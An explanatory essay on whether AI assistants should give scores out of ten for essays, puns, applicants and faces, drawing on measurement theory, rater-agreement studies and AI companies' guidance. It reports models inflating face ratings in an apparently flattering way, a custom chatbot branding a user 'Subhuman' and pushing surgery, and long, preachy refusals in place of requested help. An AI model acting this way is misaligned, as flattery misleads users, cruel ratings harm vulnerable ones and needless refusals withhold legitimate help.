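# How AI assistants should answer requests to score people, essays and ideas

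## What a score out of ten claims

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs that run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a text. People seeking advice sometimes upload a photograph, describe a business plan or paste in an essay and ask for a rating out of ten, which the assistant can nearly always produce. Researchers and developers request far more scores, because they use one model to grade the output of another. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", and most of the evidence about machine-made scores comes from studies of these judge models.

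Suppose an applicant types "rate my college application essay out of 10", pastes in the essay, and gets the answer "7.4". This looks like a measurement, and by the usual convention for reporting figures, the decimal place implies that the right value is closer to 7.4 than to 7.3 or 7.5. Scoring that precisely on a scale from 1 to 10 means telling apart 91 levels of essay quality. Something about the essay would have to make 7.4 right and 7.3 wrong.

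If there is no good answer, the score is a case of false precision, which means stating a quantity more exactly than the evidence or the concept behind it allows. Suppose a farmer tells a walker that the next village is "about five miles" away, and the walker's phone converts this to 8.05 kilometres. The conversion is correct, but "about five miles" covers anything from roughly 7.2 to 8.9 kilometres, so the farmer's estimate doesn't justify a figure given to the nearest ten metres. In this example only the evidence is weak, since a surveyor could measure the road to the metre. Essay scores raise a further doubt, because there is no unit of essay quality.

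### Better, or better by how much

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by how much one can change the numbers without losing the information they record. An ordinal scale records only order, so 1, 2, 3 could just as well be 1, 2, 50. His classic example is the hardness of minerals, and he put personality traits and grades of leather in the same class. On an interval scale, equal steps between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. A rise of ten degrees is the same rise wherever it starts, and a formula of the form x′ = ax + b converts one scale to the other. Temperature qualifies because one can check that the steps are equal by noting equal volumes of expansion.

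An essay that scores 8 is presumably better than one that scores 7, but we have no physical measurement to check whether the gap between them is the same as the gap between a 7 and a 6. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval*, makes the same observation about questionnaires, where nobody knows whether the distance from "strongly agree" to "agree" equals the distance from "agree" to "neutral". Read literally, a score of 7.4 means the essay is four tenths of the way from 7 to 8, which requires a distance to divide. Stevens considered a similar step, interpolating in a straight line inside one interval of an ordinal scale, and strictly speaking ruled it out, because we don't know that the straight line is correct. A score of 7.4 can also mean only that the essay is better than those that get 7.3 and worse than those that get 7.5. This requires only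 order, but the judge must be able to keep the 91 levels from 1.0 to 10.0 in order.

Averages have the same problem. If two readers give one essay 5 and 9, and another essay 7 and 8, the second essay leads by 7.5 to 7. If every 7 is then renumbered as 6 and every 8 as 7, the scores stay in the same order, but the first essay now leads by 7 to 6.5. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) says that public leaderboards of AI models produce systematic reversals of this sort because they routinely treat ordinal scores as interval data, and that collecting more data cannot fix the error. Stevens, though, conceded that averaging ordinal scores often gives useful results, and that the averages are wrong only to the extent that the steps between scores are unequal. An applicant whose drafts score 6.8 and then 7.4 may therefore have some reason to think the second draft is better,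 but much less reason to think it is 0.6 better.

*Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) found that changing only the numbers on judge models' rating scales moved 14.2% of benchmark scores by more than 10 points after conversion to a common scale.

### Noise, ignorance and indeterminacy

Suppose the applicant accepts a whole number and the assistant answers 7. The score can still be inexact, and the remedy depends on why. It may be noisy, so that the same judge would give the same essay an 8 tomorrow. Averaging repeated answers reduces this noise. The judge may also not know something relevant, such as which college will read the essay, what question the college set, or what the rest of the application already covers. Asking the applicant for those facts reduces this ignorance. Finally, the score may be indeterminate, meaning that several scores are equally correct because the question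 does not fix one. Neither averaging nor asking for those facts resolves indeterminacy, so someone has to make the question more precise, for instance by writing down what earns a 7 and what earns an 8.

Exam boards routinely deal with work that has no single correct mark. *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't … yet* (2019), a post by Ofqual, the regulator of school examinations in England, describes an essay on the border between showing "clear knowledge" and "detailed knowledge". If some examiners give it 7 and others 8, it would be hard to say that only the 7 is legitimate. A 2 would still be a mistake, and Ofqual adds that not every mark is legitimate and that good mark schemes and training narrow the spread.

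Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine how this affects the human ratings that researchers use to check judge models. They distinguish real differences in how raters understand the task, lapses of attention, and the effect of making raters pick one option when they find several reasonable. An examiner who would accept either 7 or 8 has to write down one of them, and a colleague with the same opinion may write down the other, so the record shows a disagreement where there was none. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for every option they find reasonable. In their test of five commercial models rating the toxicity of online comments, the judge model chosen in the usual way performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their method.

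Philosophers call this kind of indeterminacy vagueness. A word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* divides into relative and absolute ones. A boy who looks borderline obese is a relative case, because his mother can settle the question by working out his body mass index. Borderline heaps are absolute cases, because the question of how few grains make a heap is itself incomplete and no inquiry can answer it. "Good writing", charm and originality are also vague, with plenty of clear cases at both ends but no agreed boundaries and no unit. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness*, the mathematician Émile Borel held that vague words leave room for different speakers to apply them differently. If so, attentive raters who have all the facts will still disagree somewhat about an essay.

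One response is to replace yes and no with degrees. Some logicians do this with truth itself, so that "this coat is red" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The standard objection is that exact degrees of a vague quality are themselves falsely precise. Marra (2013), in *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness*, collects the classic statements of this objection. Susan Haack complained that such a logic requires us to say that a man of 5 feet 10 inches is tall to degree 0.6 rather than 0.5. Rosanna Keefe asked what could settle that her coat is red to degree 0.322 rather than 0.321. The same question applies to giving an essay 7.4 rather than 7.3. Marra adds that fixing a single degree is about as strong as an assumption can get without contradicting itself, because it rules out every possible situation but one.

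*Vagueness and mathematical precision* (2002) replies that the exact values are artefacts of a mathematical model, and that nobody should mistake them for precision in ordinary vague talk. That seems a fair defence for a logician who publishes the caveat with the model, but the caveat is missing when an applicant sees "7.4" in a chat window.

Another group of philosophers, the epistemicists, reject the idea of indeterminacy. They think vague words have sharp boundaries that people cannot discover. If they are right, the essay may have an exact score, but further inquiry would not reveal it, so the assistant is no better able to defend the decimal.

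### Agreement and accuracy

A score can be checked for reliability and validity. Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel scorings of the same thing agree, and validity is how closely a score tracks the quality it is named after. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not accurate. Similarly, an assistant that scored essays only by length would give the same essay the same score every time but would judge writing poorly. Validity does require reliability, because a score that changes at random cannot track anything.

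A common gauge of agreement between raters is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In the form that suits this case, it is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the essays:

ICC = essay variance ÷ (essay variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

A value of 1 means the raters give the same numbers. The table shows an invented example with two raters and four essays. In one version, the second rater swaps two essays that the first rater ranked next to each other. In the other, the second rater keeps the first rater's order but marks every essay two points lower.

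| Essay | First rater | Second rater, two essays reversed | Second rater, two points stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Agreement on order (rank correlation) | | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| ICC | | 0.84 | 0.45 |

The stricter rater agrees perfectly on the order of the essays but has a much lower ICC. The differences between essays contribute a variance of 1.67, the constant gap between the raters contributes 2.00, and there is no residual variance, so the ICC is 1.67 ÷ 3.67, or 0.45. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the ICC for this reason, because it measures agreement in the scores themselves and not only in rank. A uniformly strict rater does little harm when an admissions office is ranking a pile of essays. But an applicant with one score and no other essays to compare it with would get quite a different impression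 from a strict rater than from a lenient one.

The ICC also depends on which essays are scored. When the essays are all about equally good, the variance between them is small, so even mild disagreement between raters lowers the ICC.

### Where a model's number comes from

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a few characters. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software then either takes the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) points out that when a judge model gives a score, every score on the scale has a probability, but the user sees only the most probable one or a single random draw.

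A model might assign a probability of 15% to a score of 6, 45% to 7, 35% to 8 and 5% to 9. If the software takes the likeliest token, the user sees 7. If it samples from the distribution, the user sees 7 a little less than half the time and 8 about one time in three. Another essay might get 7 with a probability of 98%, and the user would see the same 7. *TrustJudge* (2025) states formally that keeping only the peak of the distribution discards its shape, so quite different distributions end up as the same score. A decimal doesn't show that the score is an average, because a model usually writes "7.4" as several tokens and picks the 4 the way it picks any other token. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judge models scored the same machine-written responses ten times each, and at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one.

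Someone who can see the probabilities can compute the mean score, which is 7.3 in the example. Wang and colleagues compared the mean with the most likely score in 120 tests of whether a judge model could pick the answer that people preferred from a pair. The mean did better in 92. Using it raised the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 84% to 88% on one benchmark when the model scored each answer separately and without first writing an explanation. A decimal can therefore carry information if it summarises a distribution. But the tests only compared answers in pairs, so they support using decimals to rank things and do not show that an essay is worth 7.3 rather than 7.2.

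Reasoning in writing before scoring narrows the distribution. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation first on that benchmark, the average standard deviation fell from about 0.8 points to about 0.3 on a nine-point scale. But with mean scores, the models judged better without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. For the smaller models, Wang and colleagues think this is because the model commits to one line of reasoning and loses the initial spread. All the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracy result may not carry over to current ones. The warning about narrow distributions is more general, because a model can put nearly all its probability on 7 even when the prompt leaves out which question the college set, or when 8 would be just as correct.

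### How closely people agree

Human readers do not score exactly either, so it would be odd to expect an assistant to. *Using personal statements in college admissions* (Niessen and Neumann, 2022) provides the closest human comparison to the applicant's request. Two raters read statements of about 250 words from 806 applicants to a Dutch psychology programme and judged each applicant's suitability on a five-point scale. The ICC for a single rater was .32, meaning that roughly a third of the variation in one rater's scores reflected differences between applicants on which the raters agreed. Two raters also scored the statements on five separate dimensions, including motivation and writing skill, using written descriptions of what earned points on the scale. This raised the ICC to .50.

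The ratings' validity did not change. They correlated at .09 with first-year grades under both methods, which is close to no relationship. Raters can therefore come to agree more closely on a score without making it a better predictor of how a student will do. Grades are hard to predict, so the result does not show that the raters misjudged the writing.

Examiners with mark schemes and training have an easier task, and their consistency varies by subject. In *Marking consistency metrics*, Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira analysed 16.4 million marking events from the summer 2017 examinations in England. They estimated how likely a candidate was to receive the "definitive" grade, the one that follows from the senior examiners' marks. The probability was 0.96 for a mathematics qualification and 0.52 for one in English language and literature. For every qualification, the probability of receiving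 the definitive grade or an adjacent one was above 0.95. They note that matching the definitive grade is a strict test, since some answers have more than one legitimate mark.

Experts reviewing other experts' work agree with each other no more than the Dutch raters did. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 70 measures of agreement between journal reviewers from 48 studies. Average agreement was low, at .34 on the measures closest to the ICC.

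A fair benchmark for an assistant that scores application essays is therefore agreement of about .3 to .5, rather than 1. Readers who agree this loosely on a five-point scale could hardly justify scoring to a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale. Ofqual has considered showing such uncertainty on exam results, so a student would see something like "173 [+/- 4]" instead of a grade B. When it consulted the public ahead of a reform in 2013, 84% of respondents wanted to keep the grades.

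## Whether to give a number or decline

Whether an assistant should give a number depends on the request. It could reasonably decline to score an essay, since careful human readers agree so loosely, or it could answer "7" and leave the applicant to interpret it. Three examples cover much of the range of requests. Someone thinks of a pun and asks the assistant to rate it out of ten. The college applicant pastes in a draft and asks for a score and feedback. A small foundation has essays from 200 scholarship applicants and asks for a score for each one because it will interview only the top half.

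### Reasons to decline

Essay quality has no unit, and several scores can be equally correct, which is a good reason to leave out the decimal in 7.4. A 7 is still informative, because vague qualities have clear cases. If nearly every competent reader would put the draft between 6 and 8, the applicant learns from a 7 that it is neither poor nor outstanding. The worry that the number measures nothing hardly arises for the pun, since nobody supposes there is an amount of funniness to get right.

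A score probably gives the foundation some information about who writes well, but it may give almost none about who will do well at university. Niessen and Neumann's correlation of .09 means that their readers' ratings accounted for less than 1% of the variation in first-year grades (.09² = .0081). Those readers were people, and a model might do better, but the foundation would need evidence of that before relying on a model's score.

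Another worry is that people will take the number as objective. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, makes this argument about AI researchers who publicly estimate the chance that AI will kill everyone. Most probabilities that ordinary people read, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving an operation, come from a well-understood procedure, so listeners assume that an expert's figure does too. Valentine imagines a financial adviser who tells a client that their portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust, and later admits to guessing. The client would be angry even if the figure was the adviser's honest opinion.

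Users may make the same assumption about a score of 7.4, because it looks like the result of a calculation. The example cannot show how many do. The person with the pun surely does not, but the applicant might, especially if the score has a decimal. Even if the foundation employee who typed the request understands how rough the scores are, the scores will end up in a spreadsheet, and colleagues who open it later will not see any caveat the assistant gave.

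The last worry is that one model judges far more people's work than any human reader does, so its taste affects more people. Suppose an applicant sends an essay to five foundations, each with an independent reader who has a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that all five reject it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If all five foundations instead use the same model, with the same 30% chance of error, and it gives the same verdict every time, the chance is 30%.

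Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its AI model, Claude, and is also used in training. They point out that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They still want Claude to share its views, while taking care not to make everyone think alike.

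Refusing to give numbers would do little to stop a model's taste from spreading, since written critiques spread it too. But a number makes it easier to keep revising an essay until the score goes up, and if thousands of applicants did that with one model, their essays would probably become more alike. This doesn't seem worth worrying about when rating puns.

### Reasons to answer

The simplest reason to give a number is that the user asked for one. An applicant who asks for a score and gets only an explanation of measurement problems can fairly complain. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own and risks paternalism. OpenAI also rejects purely literal obedience. The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked,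 and the user then decides.

That seems right for the pun and the draft, where the answer affects the person who asked for it. It is less convincing for the foundation, because the 200 applicants didn't ask for scores, and the foundation's request doesn't mean they consented.

Some also argue that users know taste is involved in a score, but that knowledge is less useful to someone who doesn't know the scorer's taste. When a friend gives a film 7 out of 10, nobody expects precision, and people can usually adjust for her taste because they remember, for example, that she gave an 8 to a film they hated. An applicant who gets one score from an assistant has no earlier scores to compare it with, and so can't tell whether a 7 is strict or generous.

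A rough score can still be useful. If the deadline is tonight, the applicant has to choose between submitting the draft, fixing a few paragraphs and starting again. A score that is off by half a point can still help with that choice, because an applicant would act differently on a 3 than on an 8.

The foundation is in a worse position, because its cut-off falls in the middle of the pile, where essays are hardest to tell apart. The agreement between the two Dutch readers gives an idea of how much worse. Suppose two readers' scores each follow a bell curve and correlate at r. The chance that both readers put an essay in the same half of the pile is then

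½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

with the angle in radians. If their ICC stands in for r, this comes to 60% for their overall impressions (.32) and 67% for the scores based on written descriptions (.50). Tossing a coin would give 50%. So of the 100 applicants whom one reader would invite, a second reader would turn away between 33 and 40. A model that merely matched a human reader would leave the foundation with the same problem.

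Finally, an assistant that refuses may send the user to a worse source. Another chatbot might tell the applicant that the draft is a 9 and needs no changes. Askell and colleagues list a similar factor for Claude to weigh when a response could do harm, which is how much difference its answer makes given what is available elsewhere. Assistants should use this argument sparingly, since almost any bad answer could be defended by pointing to a worse one. It supports scoring the applicant's draft if the assistant's score would be more honest than the alternative. The foundation might instead turn to a panel of readers with a mark scheme, which would be an improvement.

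### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Askell and colleagues want Claude to be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims it calls 80% likely should turn out to be true. They ask it to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. A bare score such as 7.4 usually conveys too much confidence. Claude conveys too little if it thinks an essay is weak but replies that writing is subjective and every essay has its strengths.

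They call the second fault "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague or non-committal answers to avoid controversy or to placate people, and they count it as a breach of honesty. The definition depends on the motive. An assistant is not guilty of it if it withholds a number because no single number is correct and then says plainly that the second half of the essay is dull, but it probably is if it gives the same reason and then avoids saying anything critical.

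Askell and colleagues also say that refusing isn't automatically safe, because failing to help has downsides of its own. They think that training a model on even a narrow rule can change its broader character. In their example, Claude is trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest, and it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A rule that Claude must never rate anything out of ten could plausibly have the same effect.

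The provision closest to scoring concerns tarot cards. If a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. This is not deceptive, because the context makes clear that Claude is answering within the practice of tarot, and the user can always ask whether Claude thinks tarot has predictive power. Askell and colleagues add that questions about alternative medicine need more care, mainly because of the potential for harm.

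A request to "rate this out of 10" does not seem to invoke a framework of this kind. By loose convention, such ratings are impressions and not measurements, but no handbook lists what earns an essay a 7. A tarot reader can look up the meaning of a card, so an answer can be accurate or inaccurate within the practice. The applicant also wants the assistant's real opinion, which the tarot enthusiast may not want. Askell and colleagues distinguish sincere assertions, which put a claim forward as true, from performative ones, which both sides know are not a direct expression of the speaker's views. The honesty rules cover only sincere assertions. The applicant's 7 is therefore covered, while a 2 out of 10 for the pun is not if the user asked Claude to rate it in the character of a bitter old comedian.

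So it seems that under this convention, an assistant can give the applicant a "7" without first explaining that essay quality has no unit, just as it can explain a tarot card without a disclaimer. But it cannot give a "9" to an essay it judges to be mediocre. The convention does not apply to the foundation, because the foundation plans to treat the scores as measurements.

A score is easier to justify when the user pastes in a published mark scheme that describes what earns each mark. Someone can then check "7 under this scheme" against the scheme's text. The assistant can give that score without claiming that the scheme captures good writing, just as it can explain what a tarot card means without claiming that tarot predicts the future.

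### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025 version) has a section on sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them. It says that a user who asks for a critique should get constructive feedback from a "firm sounding board" rather than a sponge that hands out praise. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about fast food in a hotel room, and neither of the two sample replies gives a score. One fails because it only praises the poem and doesn't mention that it departs from the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The approved reply praises the poem, mentions the syllables and suggests adding a sensory detail.

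In its section on uncertainty, OpenAI ranks five outcomes from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim without saying by how much, such as "I think" or "it might be". The ranking makes good sense for a question like the population of Paraguay. Even there it does not settle when to answer, because it gives only an order, and a model that isn't sure needs to know how far apart the outcomes are. Say that a hedged right answer is better than silence by an amount g, and that a hedged wrong answer is worse than silence by an amount l. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when

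p × g > (1 − p) × l, or equivalently p > l ÷ (g + l)

If a right answer does as much good as a wrong one does harm, the model should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only if it is at least 80% sure.

Essays raise a more basic problem, because it is unclear what p is the probability of. Suppose 7 and 8 are equally correct and 2 is a mistake. If "right" means "one of the correct scores", then 7 is right, and the model ranks highest by stating it flatly, without mentioning that 8 is just as good. If "right" means "the single correct score", no score is right, and declining ranks above giving any number. The best response under the ranking therefore depends on the meaning of "right", a word OpenAI presumably chose with factual questions in mind.

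When a user asks for an opinion, OpenAI wants the model to present it as subjective rather than uncertain. The assistant would say "I'd give it a 7" rather than "I'm not sure, but it may be a 7". This avoids suggesting that a correct score exists and the model has failed to find it. But it can mislead in another way, because people expect opinions to stay the same from one day to the next, and the same model may give the same essay an 8 when asked again.

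OpenAI has since replaced this version with one built around five values, which it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). One value is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

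A company's models may not follow its guidance. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against guidance from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model wrote 20 test prompts for each statement in the guidance, 2,360 in all, and three models judged whether each response complied. Averaged over the judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's guidance 84% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash with Google's 64% of the time. These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

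The audit's most relevant result here is on refusals. OpenAI's guidance at the time was that a refusal should normally be a single sentence with no preaching, and most models other than OpenAI's own did badly on this. Claude models did well on OpenAI's guidance overall, but many of their refusals were long and included commentary that could seem judgmental. The audit did not measure how often models refuse harmless requests, which would be the most useful thing to know about requests for a score. Still, the result suggests a risk in declining, since an applicant who asks for a number could get a lecture about scoring instead.

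### Giving the assessment without the number

An assistant that declines to give a number can still judge the work. It might tell the applicant that the opening is vivid, that the third paragraph repeats the second, and that the draft needs one more revision before sending. For most purposes this is more useful than a 7, because the applicant knows what to do next. It also avoids the false precision of a scale with 91 levels of quality.

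It's easier to be evasive with words than with a number, though. "Promising" could describe a 4 or an 8, and an assistant that wants to please can use it for both. If the applicant can't tell from the reply alone whether the assistant thinks the draft is ready, the assistant has withheld its opinion as well as the number.

Askell and colleagues suggest approaching a borderline request by imagining 1,000 different users sending Claude the same message and considering who they are likely to be. Their example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, but the method also helps in choosing between words and numbers. If 1,000 people sent "rate my college application essay out of 10", some would want encouragement, some would be comparing drafts and others would be deciding whether to submit. Nearly all of them could use an honest assessment, and adding a whole number at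 the end would harm few of them, which favours giving both. If the assistant leaves out the number and the applicant asks for it again, there is little reason to refuse, since the applicant has already seen the reasons behind the verdict.

With the foundation, the assistant has more reason to withhold the scores. It could instead help the foundation write down what it is looking for, or pick out essays that do not answer the question. Scores that affect other people also raise legal and ethical problems that a well-worded caveat won't solve.

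### When software requires a number

Sometimes only a program reads the answer. A developer might build one that sends essays to a model and expects only a whole number from 1 to 10 in return. An explanation of why quality is indeterminate would make the program fail. Worse, the program might record the missing score as 0 and put the essay at the bottom of the list.

Under OpenAI's 2025 guidance, a model whose output will be consumed by a program should return exactly what the developer asked for, in the exact format, even if the request is somewhat ambiguous. It should ask clarifying questions only when a person is there to answer them. When the output goes to a program, the model has no room to hedge, so representing uncertainty is up to the developer, who decides what fields exist and what people see on the screen.

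A number can also be useful when no person will read it as a verdict. Ahmed and colleagues scored prompts from 1 to 5 while generating them for a test, because yes-or-no judgements would mostly have been "yes" and given the search program little help in choosing its next step. The scores didn't need to be exact for this purpose. For the audit itself, they went back to true or false.

A developer who wants to preserve the uncertainty can add a field for a reason, allow an empty value when the essay is missing or unreadable, or ask for two scores instead of one. The developer can also ask for a probability for each point on the scale. Some recent systems, called decision models, take a question and an ordered list of described levels and return a probability for each level.

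In *Beyond Ranking*, Lin (2026) tested whether such probabilities can be trusted when a model judges whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Human assessors had already labelled the query-passage pairs. The vendor of Jev, a decision model, promises that its probabilities are calibrated, but only 66% of the pairs that Jev scored above 0.9 in one test collection were relevant. Lin then fitted a two-parameter correction to 2,257 labelled pairs from another collection. This removed much of the overconfidence, and the correction carried over to the first collection.

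That is encouraging for developers who have a few thousand trustworthy labels. A developer who wants to score essays would have to collect such labels first and, because human readers disagree so much about essays, decide whose judgement the probabilities should match. Without that decision, giving ten probabilities can be as falsely precise as giving one score.

If the program accepts only a single whole number, the model may as well return the middle of its range of reasonable scores. The developer should then avoid building anything that depends on a one-point difference.

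### A procedure for deciding

The arguments for giving a number and for declining are each strongest in particular circumstances, so knowing the circumstances helps an assistant a great deal in deciding between them. It can take these questions in order and can often answer them from the request itself.

1. **Does anything depend on the score?** If not, as with the pun, give a whole number and join in the fun. A disclaimer would be tiresome.
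2. **Who pays if the score is wrong?** If only the user does, the user can decide how much risk to take. Give an honest assessment, and a rough number if the user wants one. If other people would pay, the user's wish for a number is no longer enough, and the next question becomes essential.
3. **Can anyone name a target?** A target is something outside the assistant that the score should match, such as the mark under a published scheme or the average of a panel of readers. If there is one, score against it and name it. If there is none and the score would affect other people, decline the number, give whatever assessment is still useful and offer to help define a target.
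4. **Would a slightly different score change what the user does?** If a 6 and an 8 lead to the same action, a rough number is good enough. If the user has a cut-off between them, the assistant should point out that the score is too rough to settle the matter.

The last question can matter even when nobody else is involved. Suppose the applicant adds, "If it's below 8, I won't apply." Only the applicant stands to lose, which would normally be a reason to give the number. But if the assistant finds anything from 6 to 8 reasonable, the applicant would give up after hearing "7" when "8" was equally defensible. It is better to say that the draft is close to the applicant's cutoff, that a score can't settle which side it falls on, and that an hour's work on the third paragraph would probably improve it. The applicant may still decide not to apply, but not because of a difference the assistant can't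 detect.

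## When the request is to score a person

People can do much less about a 5 for their face than about a 5 for an essay, which they can revise. Users also often ask about people other than themselves. One user might upload a selfie and ask how attractive they are. Another might paste in a boyfriend's text messages and ask how selfish or intelligent he is. An employer might upload a résumé and ask how well the candidate fits a job. These requests differ in what evidence the assistant has, what the score would measure, if anything, and who is harmed if it is wrong.

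### Rating a face

When someone asks an assistant to rate their looks, it usually has one photograph, which also captures the lighting, the camera angle and a passing expression. The closest thing to a correct score is the rating a group of people would give the same photograph. A bad answer mostly harms the user who asked for it, although some of these users are children.

Many people want such ratings. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) reports that several dozen AI apps and websites offer to evaluate people's looks, some with over 7 million downloads. Al-Sibai's *Women With Body Image Issues Are Asking ChatGPT Something Terrible* relays Washington Post interviews with women who instead asked ChatGPT, a general assistant, to critique their appearance. One of them valued it for "a level of objectivity you can't get in real life".

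Some of the harshest ratings on record came from "Looksmaxxing GPT", a version of ChatGPT that an outside developer had set up with custom instructions and named after an online trend for maximising one's looks. White's *OpenAI featured chatbot is pushing extreme surgeries to “subhuman” men* describes how it scored photographs from 0 to 10 on a scale from incel forums, where men blame women for their own lack of romantic success. OpenAI listed the bot sixth in its "Lifestyle" category. It had held more than 700,000 conversations, according to Business Insider reporting cited in VICE's *You Can Use ChatGPT for Looksmaxxing, but You'll Regret It*.

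The bot placed one man at "Subhuman", with a score of 2.5–3.0. It then laid out at least eight procedures, including jaw implants and a hair transplant, put the cost of the facial surgery at $50,000 to $200,000, and predicted that he could reach 7–7.5. OpenAI at first refused to act on reports about the bot and later took it down. Even scores given as half-point ranges need evidence behind them, and nothing in White's account suggests that anyone had compared the bot's scores with people's opinions, let alone with the results of surgery.

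### What a face score can predict

Grandas and colleagues made that comparison for four general-purpose models: GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20. They used 102 photographs that 2,513 people had already rated from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average"), and gave the models the same scale. All the researchers work for, or own shares in, a company that sells beauty advice, but they registered their analysis plan in advance.

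For three of the models, the rank correlation between their scores for the faces and the average human rating was about .75. For Grok it was .58, and for a typical human rater, compared with the average of the other raters, it was .59. So for this set of photographs, most of the models predicted the group's ranking better than a typical rater did.

The models scored the faces much too high. People gave the faces an average of 3.02, while the models' averages ranged from 4.41 for GPT to 5.21 for Grok, and the models also avoided the ends of the scale. The higher averages helped lower the ICC to between .08 and .19 for a model paired with an individual person, compared with .27 for two people. If 4 means average, people rated the typical face in the set a point below average, and every model rated it somewhat above. A user who gets a 4.4 from GPT would probably feel mildly flattered, although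 GPT gave about that score to the average face in the set, which people rated about 3.

Grandas and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned in training to give agreeable answers. Their prompt didn't say whose face it was, so a user who writes "rate my face" might get an even higher score. The models also varied from run to run. Grok varied most, with an ICC between single runs of .32, compared with .70 to .79 for the others. All four are now older models. A newer one may well have a different offset, and somebody would have to measure it before correcting for it.

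Even if a model had no offset and predicted the panel's average perfectly, its score would measure only the panel's opinions, not any attractiveness beyond them. Grandas and colleagues cite two earlier studies which estimated that shared taste explains about 60% of the variation in attractiveness ratings and individual taste the other 40%. A perfect prediction of the average would therefore leave open how any particular person would respond to the face, which is probably what someone going on a date wants to know. The statement "You are a 5" can be tested only if the speaker means it as a forecast, such as "Strangers would probably put this photo near the middle."

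Predicting a panel's ratings also means predicting its prejudices. Relative to White faces, all four models rated Black faces more favourably than the human raters did, by 0.34 to 0.44 points. This is an error in predicting these raters' scores, though it may be an improvement as a judgement about faces. Gemini rated West Asian faces 0.70 points below White ones, close to the human gap of 0.61, while the other three models had smaller gaps than the human raters. The set had only about 13 Black, 10 West Asian and 9 East Asian faces, so these gaps may reflect the particular faces more than any group.

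The study's photographs all had the same lighting, pose and background, unlike selfies, so it can't show how much a bad photo lowers a person's score. In an anecdote from VICE, Looksmaxxing GPT gave the reporter Amanda Hoover a 5 for a photo with no makeup and an odd smile, then moved her up to "High-Tier Becky", a label for better-looking women, for one with lipstick and better light. Too much changed between the photos to attribute the difference to lighting alone. But an assistant that sees one selfie can't know whether it is a flattering one, and that alone is a good reason to say "this photo" rather than "you".

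### Appearance anxiety and the cruder apps

An accurate forecast would disappoint many people. In *Influence of facial shape on perceived attractiveness*, women rated their own faces at 64 out of 100 on average and men at 68, while a panel of six examiners gave both groups about 52. The panel's averages were fairly reliable, with an ICC of .79. But by the standard formula for averaging raters, the reliability of a single examiner's ratings would be only about .39, so even one professional's opinion is a poor guide to the consensus.

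Behounek (2026), in *Why Are Teens Asking AI to Rate Their Faces?*, interviewed Emily Hemendinger, a clinician at the University of Colorado who specialises in anxiety, eating disorders and body image. Hemendinger describes people uploading a picture and asking AI to "rate me really harshly". She links the wider looksmaxxing trend to depression, anxiety and low self-esteem, and says that people who come to think their looks determine their worth may avoid social events or withdraw from friends. Her account is based on clinical experience and doesn't measure the effects of face scores. People who ask for harsh ratings may already feel bad about their looks, so the requests may be more a result of their distress than a cause of it.

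She tells families not to argue with the belief by saying "you look beautiful", and to get someone with strong negative beliefs about their appearance to a therapist. For the same reason, an assistant doesn't solve the problem by giving high scores. If a user seems to be a child, asks for the harshest possible score, keeps coming back with more photos, or mentions staying at home because of how they look, the assistant should leave out the number, say why, and talk about what is going on.

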